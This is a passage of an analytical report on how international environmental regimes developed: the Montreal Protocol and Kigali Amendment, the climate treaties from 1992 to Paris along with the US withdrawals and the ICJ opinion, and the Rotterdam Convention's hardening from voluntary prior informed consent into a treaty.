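A country that phases out CFCs bears the cost itself, while the whole world shares the benefit, so every country has a reason to let the others act. The protocol counters this by restricting trade with non-parties. Parties must not import controlled chemicals from non-parties or, after a delay, export to them. Parties later also banned imports from non-parties of some products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-party can be exempt from the restrictions if it shows that it meets the protocol's controls.

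The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) why such restrictions can tip a whole group of countries into joining. Suppose there are eleven identical countries, and each gains 1 from trading with each of the other ten. Phasing out CFCs costs a country 4 more than it gains from its own phase-out. Without trade restrictions, joining leaves a country 4 worse off however many others have joined, because outsiders also benefit from the cleaner air.

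Now suppose that members trade only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If *m* other countries have joined, a country gets *m* − 4 by joining and 10 − *m* by staying out. It should join if

*m* − 4 > 10 − *m*, that is, if *m* > 7.

A country gets −2 from joining and 8 from staying out if two others are members, but 5 from joining and 1 from staying out if nine others are. So the outcome is stable only if nobody joins or everybody does, and the difficulty is getting membership past seven. A treaty can do this by taking effect only once enough states have ratified it. If the threshold is nine, no country risks being bound to a small group with few trading partners. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, which was impossible without the largest users.

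The example exaggerates the penalty, since the actual restrictions covered only CFCs and related goods. But exporters of refrigerators and electronics had reason to worry about them, and South Korea, a large exporter of both, joined in 1992. The threat was also believable because members had their own reasons to enforce the ban. If they had kept buying CFCs from non-members, production would have moved to those countries.

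China and India had stayed out in 1987 and wanted money before they would join. At London the developed countries agreed to pay developing countries' extra costs of meeting the controls through a Multilateral Fund, whose governing committee has equal numbers of members from each group. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Because the money and the trade restrictions arrived within a few years of each other, the accession dates cannot show how much each contributed to the two countries' decisions to join.

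The fund still pays for phase-outs, though donors are now giving less than the protocol's experts think necessary. The protocol's technology and economics panel estimated that the fund needs between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, the Ozone Secretariat reported.

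### What the Vienna Convention contributed

The dates of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol do not fit the theory that weak treaties create the institutions for strong ones, although their sequence does. The convention entered into force in September 1988, a year after governments had adopted the protocol. Its conference of the parties did not yet exist when governments negotiated the protocol, so, as Gehring points out, the talks took place inside UNEP. The scientific advice also came from outside the convention. The Coordinating Committee on the Ozone Layer, which UNEP had founded in 1977, assessed the evidence for the negotiators until the protocol was in place. Its members were a limited number of interested governments and industry associations. Industry had to take part because only the producers could supply the production figures needed for the models.

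The Vienna conference did pass the resolution that kept the talks going. UNEP organised two workshops in 1986, where officials and experts compared ways of controlling CFCs without having to defend national positions. The workshops helped both sides drop the proposals that had deadlocked them. But the conference could have passed the resolution without adopting a convention, and UNEP's governing council could have ordered new talks itself. The convention may have saved some months, and it gave the protocol a parent treaty with procedures already settled. There is little evidence that signing it changed what any major government wanted.

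American policy changed partly because an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to regulate CFCs. The settlement committed the agency to decide on new rules by late 1987. Faced with possible domestic controls, American producers preferred international ones that would also bind their European competitors. In September 1986 an industry alliance and DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, publicly supported international limits. Members of Congress also proposed trade restrictions against countries that failed to act, which gave European governments a reason to take the talks seriously.

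The EPA's cost-benefit analysis suggests that the United States might have acted even without a treaty. It estimated that the Montreal controls would cost the country about $21 billion and, even if no other country took part, bring it more than a trillion dollars in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. The figures cover more than a century and depend heavily on the value placed on a life, but no plausible correction would make the costs exceed the benefits. Major powers can rarely get such a large return from acting alone on an international problem.

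The influence of new science is harder to assess. The ozone hole alarmed the public, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, held that it did not drive the Montreal agreement, since its cause was still unknown. The decisive measurements came from an aircraft expedition over Antarctica that was under way during the conference. Until then, the case for controls rested on theory and models. Governments therefore accepted a 50 per cent cut before they had proof, which suggests that years of joint assessment had helped persuade them. The assessments began eight years before the Vienna Convention, so this is evidence for starting shared scientific work early.

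The Montreal Protocol also came before substitutes were ready. DuPont had largely stopped looking for them in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation receded, and said in 1986 that it could have some ready in about five years if the market justified the expense. The protocol created that market because companies knew that the supply of CFCs would shrink on a fixed schedule. Electronics firms, which used one CFC to clean circuit boards, found that they could often wash the boards with water or skip the cleaning.

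The Montreal Protocol is much better evidence for incrementalism than the Vienna Convention. Its first cuts made deeper ones cheaper, and its panels told governments by how much. But some of the credit for the deeper cuts belongs to new science from outside the protocol. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere as well. DuPont, which had told senators earlier that month that it saw no need for a drastic cut, announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. The panel's findings would probably have produced pressure for a phase-out even without the protocol.

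James Murdoch and Todd Sandler tested how much the original protocol had changed behaviour in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997). They found that, among some sixty countries, many had cut CFC emissions between 1986 and 1989 by well over what the protocol required. The pattern fitted a model in which each country cut emissions in its own interest, with richer countries cutting more. They concluded that the protocol might have been largely symbolic in those years. However, countries may also have cut early because they expected stricter rules, as with European sulphur emissions before the Helsinki Protocol, and the study ends before the London phase-out, the trade restrictions and the fund had taken effect. The findings are a reason to doubt the importance of the 1987 targets, but they are much weaker evidence about the regime that grew from them.

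### The ozone layer since, and the Kigali Amendment

The parties have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The latest complete United Nations assessment dates from 2022, and the full 2026 report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). The 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole.

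The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of how well the treaty is working. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Ozone concentrations inside the 2026 hole were still higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

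Claims about what the protocol prevented need the same care as the acid rain estimates. In a simulation published in 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 if production of ozone-depleting chemicals had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. This is a fair picture of a world in which nobody ever regulates these chemicals. Even without the treaty, however, the United States and others would probably have acted once the damage became obvious, so the simulation is a poor guide to what the treaty itself prevented.

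The protocol also created a new climate problem, because companies replaced CFCs and then HCFCs with HFCs. By 2016, consumption of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. The parties negotiated for seven years before agreeing on cuts at Kigali in October 2016. Because HFCs were a new category, the parties had to use an amendment instead of an adjustment, and 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified it. Developing countries have until 2045 or 2047 to reach their final cuts of 80 or 85 per cent, depending on their group. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and the amendment should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

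In 2016, the Vienna Convention finally gave the parties something a resolution could not have: a legal basis for controlling HFCs, which are greenhouse gases but do not deplete ozone. A treaty on ozone-depleting substances had no obvious authority over HFCs, so the parties relied on the convention's general duty to protect health and the environment. The 1985 wording of that duty was broad enough to cover changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

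Gaps remain in what the protocol covers and in what the parties can check. It exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) project, according to SciTechDaily, that leakage at current rates would delay the recovery of the ozone layer from 2066 to 2073. Atmospheric measurements are also persistently inconsistent with the emissions that countries report for HFC-23, one of the most potent greenhouse gases under the protocol. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

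## Climate: from the 1992 convention to Kyoto and Paris

The governments that negotiated the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change borrowed the format of the ozone regime, and at first the climate regime grew in much the same way. The 1992 convention set no binding limits on greenhouse gases, but the Kyoto Protocol added them five years later. Kyoto's limits never covered most of the world's emissions, and in the 2015 Paris Agreement governments turned to pledges that each state writes for itself.

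### From Rio to Kyoto

The convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the United States insisted that developed countries' goal of returning emissions to 1990 levels in 2000 should not be legally binding. The Senate then approved the convention without opposition, and President George H. W. Bush called it a "first step". It entered into force in March 1994.

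The convention also obliged its parties to review, at their first meeting, whether these commitments were adequate. They met in Berlin in 1995, decided that they were not, and agreed to negotiate numerical limits for developed countries by 1997. This decision, known as the Berlin Mandate, is better evidence for framework conventions than the Vienna Convention is. The climate convention itself scheduled the review, and its conference of the parties launched the talks that followed. (European governments had already wanted binding targets in 1992, so they would probably have pressed for them again anyway.)

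The mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries. This division came from the convention, which lists the developed countries in an annex and gives them more obligations. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any treaty that limited American emissions without setting limits for developing countries in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. A few years later, China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide, and it still had no limit on its emissions. The 1992 list had made it easy for developing countries to join the convention, but it made the next agreement much harder for the United States to accept.

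### How Kyoto's targets worked

The Kyoto Protocol limited the emissions of 38 countries and the European Community between 2008 and 2012. The limits covered six greenhouse gases or groups of gases, and together they amounted to a cut of about 5 per cent from 1990 levels. The Community accepted a cut of 8 per cent, the United States 7, and Japan and Canada 6. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8 per cent more than it had in 1990.

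Each limit worked as a five-year budget. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and promised an 8 per cent cut received allowances for 5 × 92 = 460 million tonnes. If it emitted 480 million, it had to cover the extra 20 million, either by buying spare allowances from another country with a limit or by paying for projects that reduced emissions elsewhere. The Clean Development Mechanism issued credits for such projects in developing countries. A country that still fell short would lose 1.3 times the shortfall, in this case 26 million tonnes, from its budget for the next period, and could not sell allowances in the meantime.

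Scott Barrett saw early on that this penalty was weak. Governments had yet to negotiate the next period's limits, so a country facing a deduction could hold out for a looser limit, or leave. Canada ratified the protocol in 2002 but later withdrew. By 2009 its emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, said buying enough credits would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars, and complained that the protocol did not cover the two largest emitters. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the first period and well before anyone was due to check the budgets.

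The protocol nearly failed to enter into force. It needed 55 ratifications, including developed countries that together had produced at least 55 per cent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, refused to ratify, so the protocol could not reach the threshold without Russia, which had 17 per cent. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization. In 2012 the parties agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020, but Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no new targets. The amendment that created the second period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

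### What Kyoto changed

All 36 countries that took full part in the first period kept to their limits, as Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen showed in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016), though nine of them emitted more than their original budgets and had to make up the difference. As a group, the countries emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed. But some 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", a surplus created by the collapse of the former Soviet bloc's economies in the 1990s. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about this kind of compliance record, since several countries had promised no greater cuts than had already happened.

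Economists have tried to separate the protocol's effect on emissions from other influences. In *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict whether a country took on a Kyoto target. Governments that favour one multilateral treaty tend to favour others, and membership of the court should not itself affect emissions. They estimated that a Kyoto target reduced a country's own emissions by about 7 per cent but did not reduce its carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making the goods it imports.

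Nada Maamoun's *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success* (2019) also estimated a reduction of about 7 per cent, using a version of the synthetic control method that Isaksen applied to acid rain. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler's *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017) also used synthetic controls but found little evidence of an effect. A modest fall in domestic emissions seems the most likely result. The effect on global emissions is less clear, because some production may have moved to countries without limits.

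Kyoto's more durable legacy may be the European Union's carbon market, which European governments opened in 2005, largely to meet their targets. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin estimated in 2020 that it had cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or 3.8 per cent of the Union's total, even though allowance prices were low for most of that time. The market kept running after the protocol's targets lapsed, and by then it had its own officials, data and laws. Supporters of early steps say international commitments can produce these at home.

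### Copenhagen and Paris

In Copenhagen in December 2009, governments failed to agree on a treaty to follow Kyoto. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short political text, the Copenhagen Accord, which invited each country to submit its own target for 2020. A few states objected, so the full conference only "took note" of it. A year later in Cancún, the parties adopted a non-binding agreement that built on the accord and, as Just Security points out, moved away from Kyoto by covering both developed and developing countries.

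The Paris Agreement of December 2015 put this approach into a treaty. Its goal is to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every party must prepare a pledge, officially a "nationally determined contribution", submit a new one every five years, and report on its emissions and progress. Each pledge should go further than the last, and every five years the parties assess their collective progress. Lawyers call this arrangement pledge and review. States choose what to pledge, the treaty does not require them to achieve it, and its compliance committee cannot impose penalties.

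Negotiators wrote the Paris Agreement with the US Senate in mind. The final draft said that developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emission targets. American officials noticed the word a few hours before the agreement's adoption and said they could not accept it, because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval. Conference officials announced that "shall" was a drafting error and changed it to "should". President Obama could then join without a Senate vote. The agreement entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption, whereas the Kyoto Protocol had taken more than seven years.

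| Agreement | Who had emission commitments | Commitment | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, 1992 | Developed countries | Return to 1990 levels in 2000 | Binding treaty, non-binding aim |
| Kyoto, 1997 | 38 countries and the European Community | National limits for 2008–2012 | Binding limits |
| Copenhagen and Cancún, 2009–2010 | Any country that chose to pledge | National pledges for 2020 | Non-binding |
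| Paris, 2015 | All parties | A new national pledge every five years | Binding duty to pledge and report, but not to achieve the pledge |

The regime therefore became more binding between 1992 and 1997 and less binding after that. Paris is still stricter than the 1992 convention in some ways, since developing countries must also pledge and report regularly, but it is weaker than Kyoto because it does not require states to meet specific limits. Governments gave up binding limits to include more countries. The countries bound by Kyoto's limits produced a shrinking share of world emissions, and China, India and the United States would not accept such limits. In 2015, hardly any government thought a treaty with Kyoto's kind of obligation could have Paris's membership.

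States do not always meet even their binding duties under Paris. New pledges for 2035 were due in 2025, but only about two-thirds of countries had submitted one in time for the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) assessment of October 2026 (summary in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026).

### Warming projections since Paris

Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years*, which adds up the policies and targets of 40 governments, reports that the policies in place in 2015 would have led to about 3.6°C of warming by 2100. By 2025 its estimate had fallen to about 2.6°C. The group credits Paris with national reforms that "would likely not have happened otherwise", and one of its partner organisations makes the same case in Climate Analytics' *What has the Paris Agreement done for us?*

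It is hard to say how much of this fall Paris caused, mainly because solar panels became far cheaper over the same decade. UNEP finds that countries installed solar and wind power faster than even the most optimistic forecasts had predicted. Utilities would have bought cheap panels without any treaty. But Germany and other countries had subsidised solar when it was expensive, partly out of concern for the climate, and those subsidies helped bring the price down.

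Warming projections improved until about 2020 and then stalled, although Paris's five-year cycle is meant to make each round of pledges stronger than the last. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects warming of 2.7°C under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. The current-policies figure rose slightly, mostly because of updated data. UNEP's projection under current policies did fall, from 3.1°C in its 2024 report to 2.8°C in its 2025 report, but changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of that drop, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025).

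UNEP's 2026 report compares the new pledges with the cuts needed to meet the temperature goals. For the first time, it treats warming of more than 1.5°C as unavoidable, and measures the pledges against a path where warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

| Cut in world emissions from 2025 levels | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if states carry them out in full | 5–8% | 11–15% |
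| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2025. Even if states carry out their pledges, including those that depend on foreign aid or other conditions, emissions in 2035 will be 6 billion tonnes above the 2°C path and 16 billion above the 1.5°C path. However, emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

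Most of the pledges also require little beyond what governments were already doing. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that UNEP projects 2.6°C of warming if states keep all their promises and 2.8°C if they only continue their current policies. If a country's target is weaker than what its existing policies will deliver, Climate Action Tracker's rule is to ignore the target and use the policies. When states set their own obligations, many seem to promise roughly what they expect to do anyway.

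### The American withdrawals

The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026, a year after giving the notice recorded in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). It has also given notice that it will leave the 1992 convention. That withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), so it is still formally a party in December 2026. It is the first country to announce that it wants to leave the convention, which nearly every state has joined, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

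The United States had already stopped taking part in practice. In 2025 it skipped key meetings and did not submit an emissions report that the convention requires. It was also officially absent from the convention's annual conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, although American lawmakers and governors attended and promised that their country would return to the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). It could return quickly, because a state becomes a party to the convention 90 days after it files the papers and can join the Paris Agreement 30 days after that. Just Security argues that a future president could rely on the Senate's 1992 consent to rejoin the convention.

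A US president can join the Paris Agreement without the Senate, and a later president can leave it the same way. The agreement's soft wording allowed about nine years of American membership, with one interruption. The direct effect of the departure on warming looks small. The UNEP report's lead author estimates it at about 0.1°C by the end of the century. That estimate excludes any effect on other governments, which may do less if the largest historical emitter does nothing.

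### The World Court's opinion

While the United States was withdrawing, the International Court of Justice clarified what the treaties' vague duties legally require. At Vanuatu's initiative, the UN General Assembly had asked the court what international law requires of states on climate change. *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) is an advisory opinion, so it is not binding, but national courts and governments give such opinions considerable weight.

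The Court held that states have limited freedom in setting their Paris pledges. A pledge's content matters, not just its preparation, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. Each pledge must go further than the one before. The Court also read later decisions by the parties as having made 1.5°C the agreement's primary temperature goal, although the treaty's text puts 2°C first, according to ELAW's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). It also held that states outside the treaties still have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate under customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. Leaving the convention therefore does not free the United States from every obligation.

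Judges have begun to use the opinion. Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that a Dutch court cited it in finding that the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. A Brazilian federal court relied on it in requiring officials to consider climate effects when licensing coal-fired power plants. In May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to allAfrica (2026). The United States had pressed Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution and voted against it.

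Courts can therefore make a treaty more demanding without a new negotiation, by interpreting its general phrases strictly. The governments that accepted those phrases in 2015 might have refused them if they had foreseen this, and future negotiators may write more cautiously. It is too early to see any effect on emissions, and most countries where courts can force a government to act are not among the largest emitters.

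### Whether the convention took the place of action

In *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (2021), Isak Stoddard, Kevin Anderson and colleagues asked why three decades of climate diplomacy had not reduced emissions. Annual carbon dioxide emissions were by then about 60 per cent higher than in 1990. They mainly blame the power of fossil fuel companies and their political allies, but also fault climate policies that favour distant targets, market mechanisms and future technologies over immediate cuts.

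Rising emissions alone do not show that the convention displaced anything, because they might have risen faster without it. The Clean Development Mechanism is better evidence. Each credit allowed a rich country to emit an extra tonne at home because a project abroad had supposedly avoided one. A 2016 study for the European Commission, led by Martin Cames, found that 85 per cent of the projects it examined would probably have gone ahead without the credits. Where that was so, the credits let rich countries cut less at home without producing any additional cut abroad.

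Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who has attended many environmental negotiations, goes further and argues in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) that states sometimes deliberately create bodies that cannot make or carry out policy. Such a body hides the failure of negotiations from the public and pre-empts stronger action by giving the impression that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

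Forests are Dimitrov's clearest case. Governments could not agree on a forest convention at Rio in 1992, so they issued a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. Two temporary forums followed, and in 2000 governments set up the permanent United Nations Forum on Forests, which can discuss and recommend but cannot oblige any state to protect a forest. There is still no global forest treaty, while the climate convention led to two further treaties in the same three decades. Many governments, Malaysia and India in particular, opposed any binding rules on forests. That opposition led to the weaker start in 1992, and it could explain the later failure just as well as the lack of a convention could.

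Dimitrov also counts the Copenhagen Accord as empty, and it did help heads of government hide a failure. But the pledges that countries filed under it became the model for Paris, so even an agreement that governments adopt to save face can later prove useful.

Defenders of the convention reply that its reporting, science and annual meetings made Paris possible. The science is the weakest part of this claim, because governments set up the IPCC in 1988, four years before the convention, and could have kept it going without one. The reporting contributed more, since developed countries had compiled emission inventories for two decades by 2015 and Paris extended this working system to everyone else. The annual meetings also helped after Copenhagen, because the next conference was already scheduled and the parties could start again within a year. But the United States and China worked out much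 of the political agreement between themselves, outside these meetings, and announced their targets together in November 2014, a year before Paris.

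## Hazardous chemicals and tobacco: voluntary codes that became treaties

The ozone and climate regimes each began with a weak treaty. For hazardous chemicals, governments started with voluntary rules, operated them for nine years and then adopted a treaty with much the same procedure. Lawyers call this "hardening". Tobacco control also moved from voluntary measures to a treaty, but its early measures were only resolutions, which gave negotiators much less to build on.

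### The voluntary procedure

World trade in chemicals grew quickly in the 1960s and 1970s, and manufacturers could often export pesticides that their own governments had banned. Many importing countries had no specialists to assess the risks. In 1985 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a voluntary code of conduct on pesticides. Peter Hough traces the code to the disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, the year before. UNEP's London Guidelines followed in 1987 and covered industrial chemicals too. Both documents recommended that governments tell each other which chemicals they had banned or severely restricted.

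In 1989 FAO and UNEP added a stronger rule, prior informed consent, under which companies should export a listed chemical to a country only if its government has received information about the dangers and agreed to the import. UNEP/FAO's *Overview of the Prior Informed Consent and Information Exchange Procedures* (1995) explains how it worked. A government joined by naming a national authority, often its pesticide regulator, to handle the paperwork. For each listed chemical, the authority received a guidance document on uses, toxicity and bans elsewhere, and had 90 days to accept imports, refuse them or set conditions. It could also give an interim answer and ask for more time or help. Twice a year, FAO and UNEP sent all the answers to every participating country, and exporting governments were supposed to stop shipments that went against an importing country's answer.

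A country that refused a chemical had to refuse it from every foreign supplier and stop making it at home, so it could not use the procedure to protect its own manufacturers. When a country did not answer, exporters could continue shipping the chemical only if the country had imported it before, had registered it for use or had asked for it.

By December 1995, 144 countries had named a national authority. The procedure cost FAO and UNEP about $1.2 million over two years, not counting training. So when treaty talks opened in Brussels in March 1996, negotiators had a working network, standard forms and a realistic budget.

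They also had a record of what had gone wrong. The organisers had recognised early on that looking for national bans would miss some of the most dangerous pesticides, because a product that may be acceptable where farmers wear protective clothing can be deadly where they don't. They therefore added a separate route for acutely toxic pesticides that cause harm in developing countries. In 1994 their expert group concluded that guidance limited to one formulation of a pesticide was of little practical use to those countries, and decided to cover the active ingredient as well. Reporting was also poor. Each country was meant to list everything it had banned or severely restricted, but in January 1996 the organisers could circulate lists from only 28. Because the procedure produced records, anyone could count the gaps. It is reasonable to ask the same of any voluntary scheme meant as a trial, including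 AI companies' commitments.

The political scientist David Victor studied the procedure in 1998, in *Learning by Doing in the Nonbinding International Regime to Manage Trade in Hazardous Chemicals and Pesticides*. He thought it helped that the procedure was voluntary, because governments could try out rules they would have been slow to accept as law and change them as problems appeared.

### Why governments and industry accepted a treaty

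The chemical industry at first opposed binding consent rules. According to Hough, it accepted them in the early 1990s after a campaign by the Pesticide Action Network, an alliance of environmental and health groups. The voluntary procedure had probably made the change easier, since companies could see that it didn't affect most of their trade. European exporters also had a competitive reason to want a treaty. The European Community made the procedure compulsory for its members in 1992, and a treaty would put competitors elsewhere under the same rules, much as American CFC producers had wanted for their competitors.

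At the 1992 Rio summit, governments set a target of full participation in the procedure by 2000, including "possible mandatory applications", as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–14 March 1998* (1998) records. The governing bodies of FAO and UNEP authorised negotiations in 1994 and 1995. After two years of talks, governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998, and it entered into force in February 2004. Until then, governments applied the new rules voluntarily, and more than 170 countries named some 265 national authorities to administer them, according to the Convention's own history of the negotiations.

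The treaty changed several parts of the procedure:

| | Voluntary procedure | Rotterdam Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Bans or severe restrictions needed to propose a chemical | One country, or five if the bans date from before 1992 | At least one country in each of two regions |
| How a chemical joins the list | FAO and UNEP apply agreed criteria, with expert advice | All parties agree by consensus, on an expert committee's recommendation |
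| Time for importing countries to answer | 90 days | Nine months |
| Exporting country's duty to respect the answer | Voluntary | Legally binding |

The voluntary phase clearly shaped the treaty, which kept the voluntary scheme's national authorities, guidance documents and separate route for dangerous pesticide formulations. Some agreement on notifying importers seems likely even without that phase, because campaigners and importing countries wanted binding rules and Europe had its own law. But negotiators would probably have needed longer and made more mistakes.

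### How a pesticide gets onto the list

Carbosulfan is a pesticide that farmers use on rice, cotton and vegetables. It kills insects and tiny soil worms, and is also toxic to people. Countries in at least two regions notified the secretariat that they had banned or severely restricted it, which started the process of adding it to the treaty's list. The convention's Chemical Review Committee, a group of government-appointed experts, checked the notifications against the treaty's criteria, drafted a guidance document and recommended listing.

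The conference of the parties had to make the final decision. In 2017 it agreed that carbosulfan met all the criteria, but could not reach consensus on listing it. It failed again at the next three meetings, according to the draft report of its twelfth meeting (Rotterdam Convention, 2025). Nobody objected at the twelfth meeting, and the listing took effect for all parties on 22 October 2025.

Each party then has to decide whether to allow imports. If one refuses, the secretariat tells the others, and every exporting party must make sure that its companies comply. Listing is not a ban, so countries can still buy and use carbosulfan. If a chemical is not on the list, an exporting country that has banned it at home must notify the importing government before the first shipment and every year after that, but need not wait for consent.

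### What the binding version achieved

Krueger (2000), in *Information in International Environmental Governance*, compared the 1989 procedure with the 1998 one and found that the new version had made the exchange of information clearer and more transparent. Countries that could not produce such information themselves found it especially relevant. Krueger describes the new procedure as legally binding, but the study appeared more than three years before the convention entered into force. Governments were still applying the new rules voluntarily, so the improvement must have come from better rules rather than their legal force.

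Evidence from the years since 2004 is mixed. *The effectiveness of global chemicals treaties* (Selin, 2023) reviews a study by Zou and colleagues of more than 66,000 trade records for 46 listed chemicals up to 2019. Total trade in these chemicals grew, largely because of ethylene dichloride, but trade fell for more than 70 per cent of the highly hazardous ones. An earlier study also found that countries imported less of the listed chemicals after joining the convention. Selin cautions that private farming standards and other factors outside the treaty may have contributed to the decline, and that reducing trade is not one of the treaty's stated goals.

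A better test is whether exporters respect a refusal, since that is the duty the treaty made binding. Zou and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the trade by volume went to countries that had answered "no consent". The figure depends on incomplete customs data and on governments reporting their decisions correctly, so it could be very inaccurate. It also leaves out exports from the United States, a major exporter that never joined the convention. Even a much lower figure would mean that many exporting governments were failing to do what they had promised. Nobody has comparable figures for the voluntary years, so we cannot tell whether governments did any worse before the promise was binding.

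### Asbestos and the veto

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, causes cancer, and builders in many countries still use it in cement products. The parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for listing, but a few have blocked the listing ever since. In 2011 the objectors included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011).

At the May 2025 meeting in Geneva, 33 countries and the European Union spoke in favour of listing chrysotile (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025, *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*). Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that it was harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. India, Belarus and Laos cited chrysotile's importance to their economies. Zimbabwe asked for a delay until there was new evidence. The parties put chrysotile on the agenda of their next meeting, as they had done many times before.

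Only Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan appear among the objectors in both years. Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, after its last asbestos mines had stopped working and Quebec's government had withdrawn support for reopening one. That looks more like the result of changed economic interests than of persuasion at annual or biennial meetings. It also didn't change the outcome, because under a consensus rule one remaining producer can block a listing. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a large majority can tighten controls on chemicals already listed.

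Chrysotile is the oldest blocked case, but it is no longer unusual. In 2025 the parties considered ten chemicals for listing. They accepted carbosulfan and a concentrated form of fenthion, which African countries spray on flocks of quelea, a bird that eats grain crops. They deferred the other eight, including the pesticide chlorpyrifos, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025). Days earlier, parties to the Stockholm Convention, a separate treaty on long-lasting pollutants, had agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, with exemptions, but many of the same governments then failed to agree that countries should be told before receiving a shipment of it.

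The Earth Negotiations Bulletin attributes most of the remaining blocks to countries that produce the chemicals. The objections to carbosulfan and fenthion had come from countries that used them, and users can change their minds when they find a substitute. One observer at the meeting wondered whether the secretariat's help with other ways of controlling quelea had resolved the objections to fenthion. Producers would still stand to lose sales if they received such help.

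Objectors say that listing a chemical now does more than share information about it. FAO's code of conduct now treats pesticides on the Rotterdam list as highly hazardous, and some governments complain that private certification schemes then refuse crops grown with them. Supporters of listing cite a study that found no conclusive evidence of an effect on prices or trade, and observers pointed out that major certifiers had already marked the disputed chemicals as hazardous. If the objectors are right, the information rule has changed behaviour more than its drafters intended, and this has made governments less willing to extend it.

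Failing to list a chemical may also do harm. Trade unions told the 2025 meeting that the asbestos industry cites chrysotile's absence from the list as proof that it is safe to use. In 2023 some parties proposed a second list for blocked chemicals, which would bind only the countries that ratified it. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed. In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed letting the parties drop any item left unresolved after three meetings, but later withdrew the proposal.

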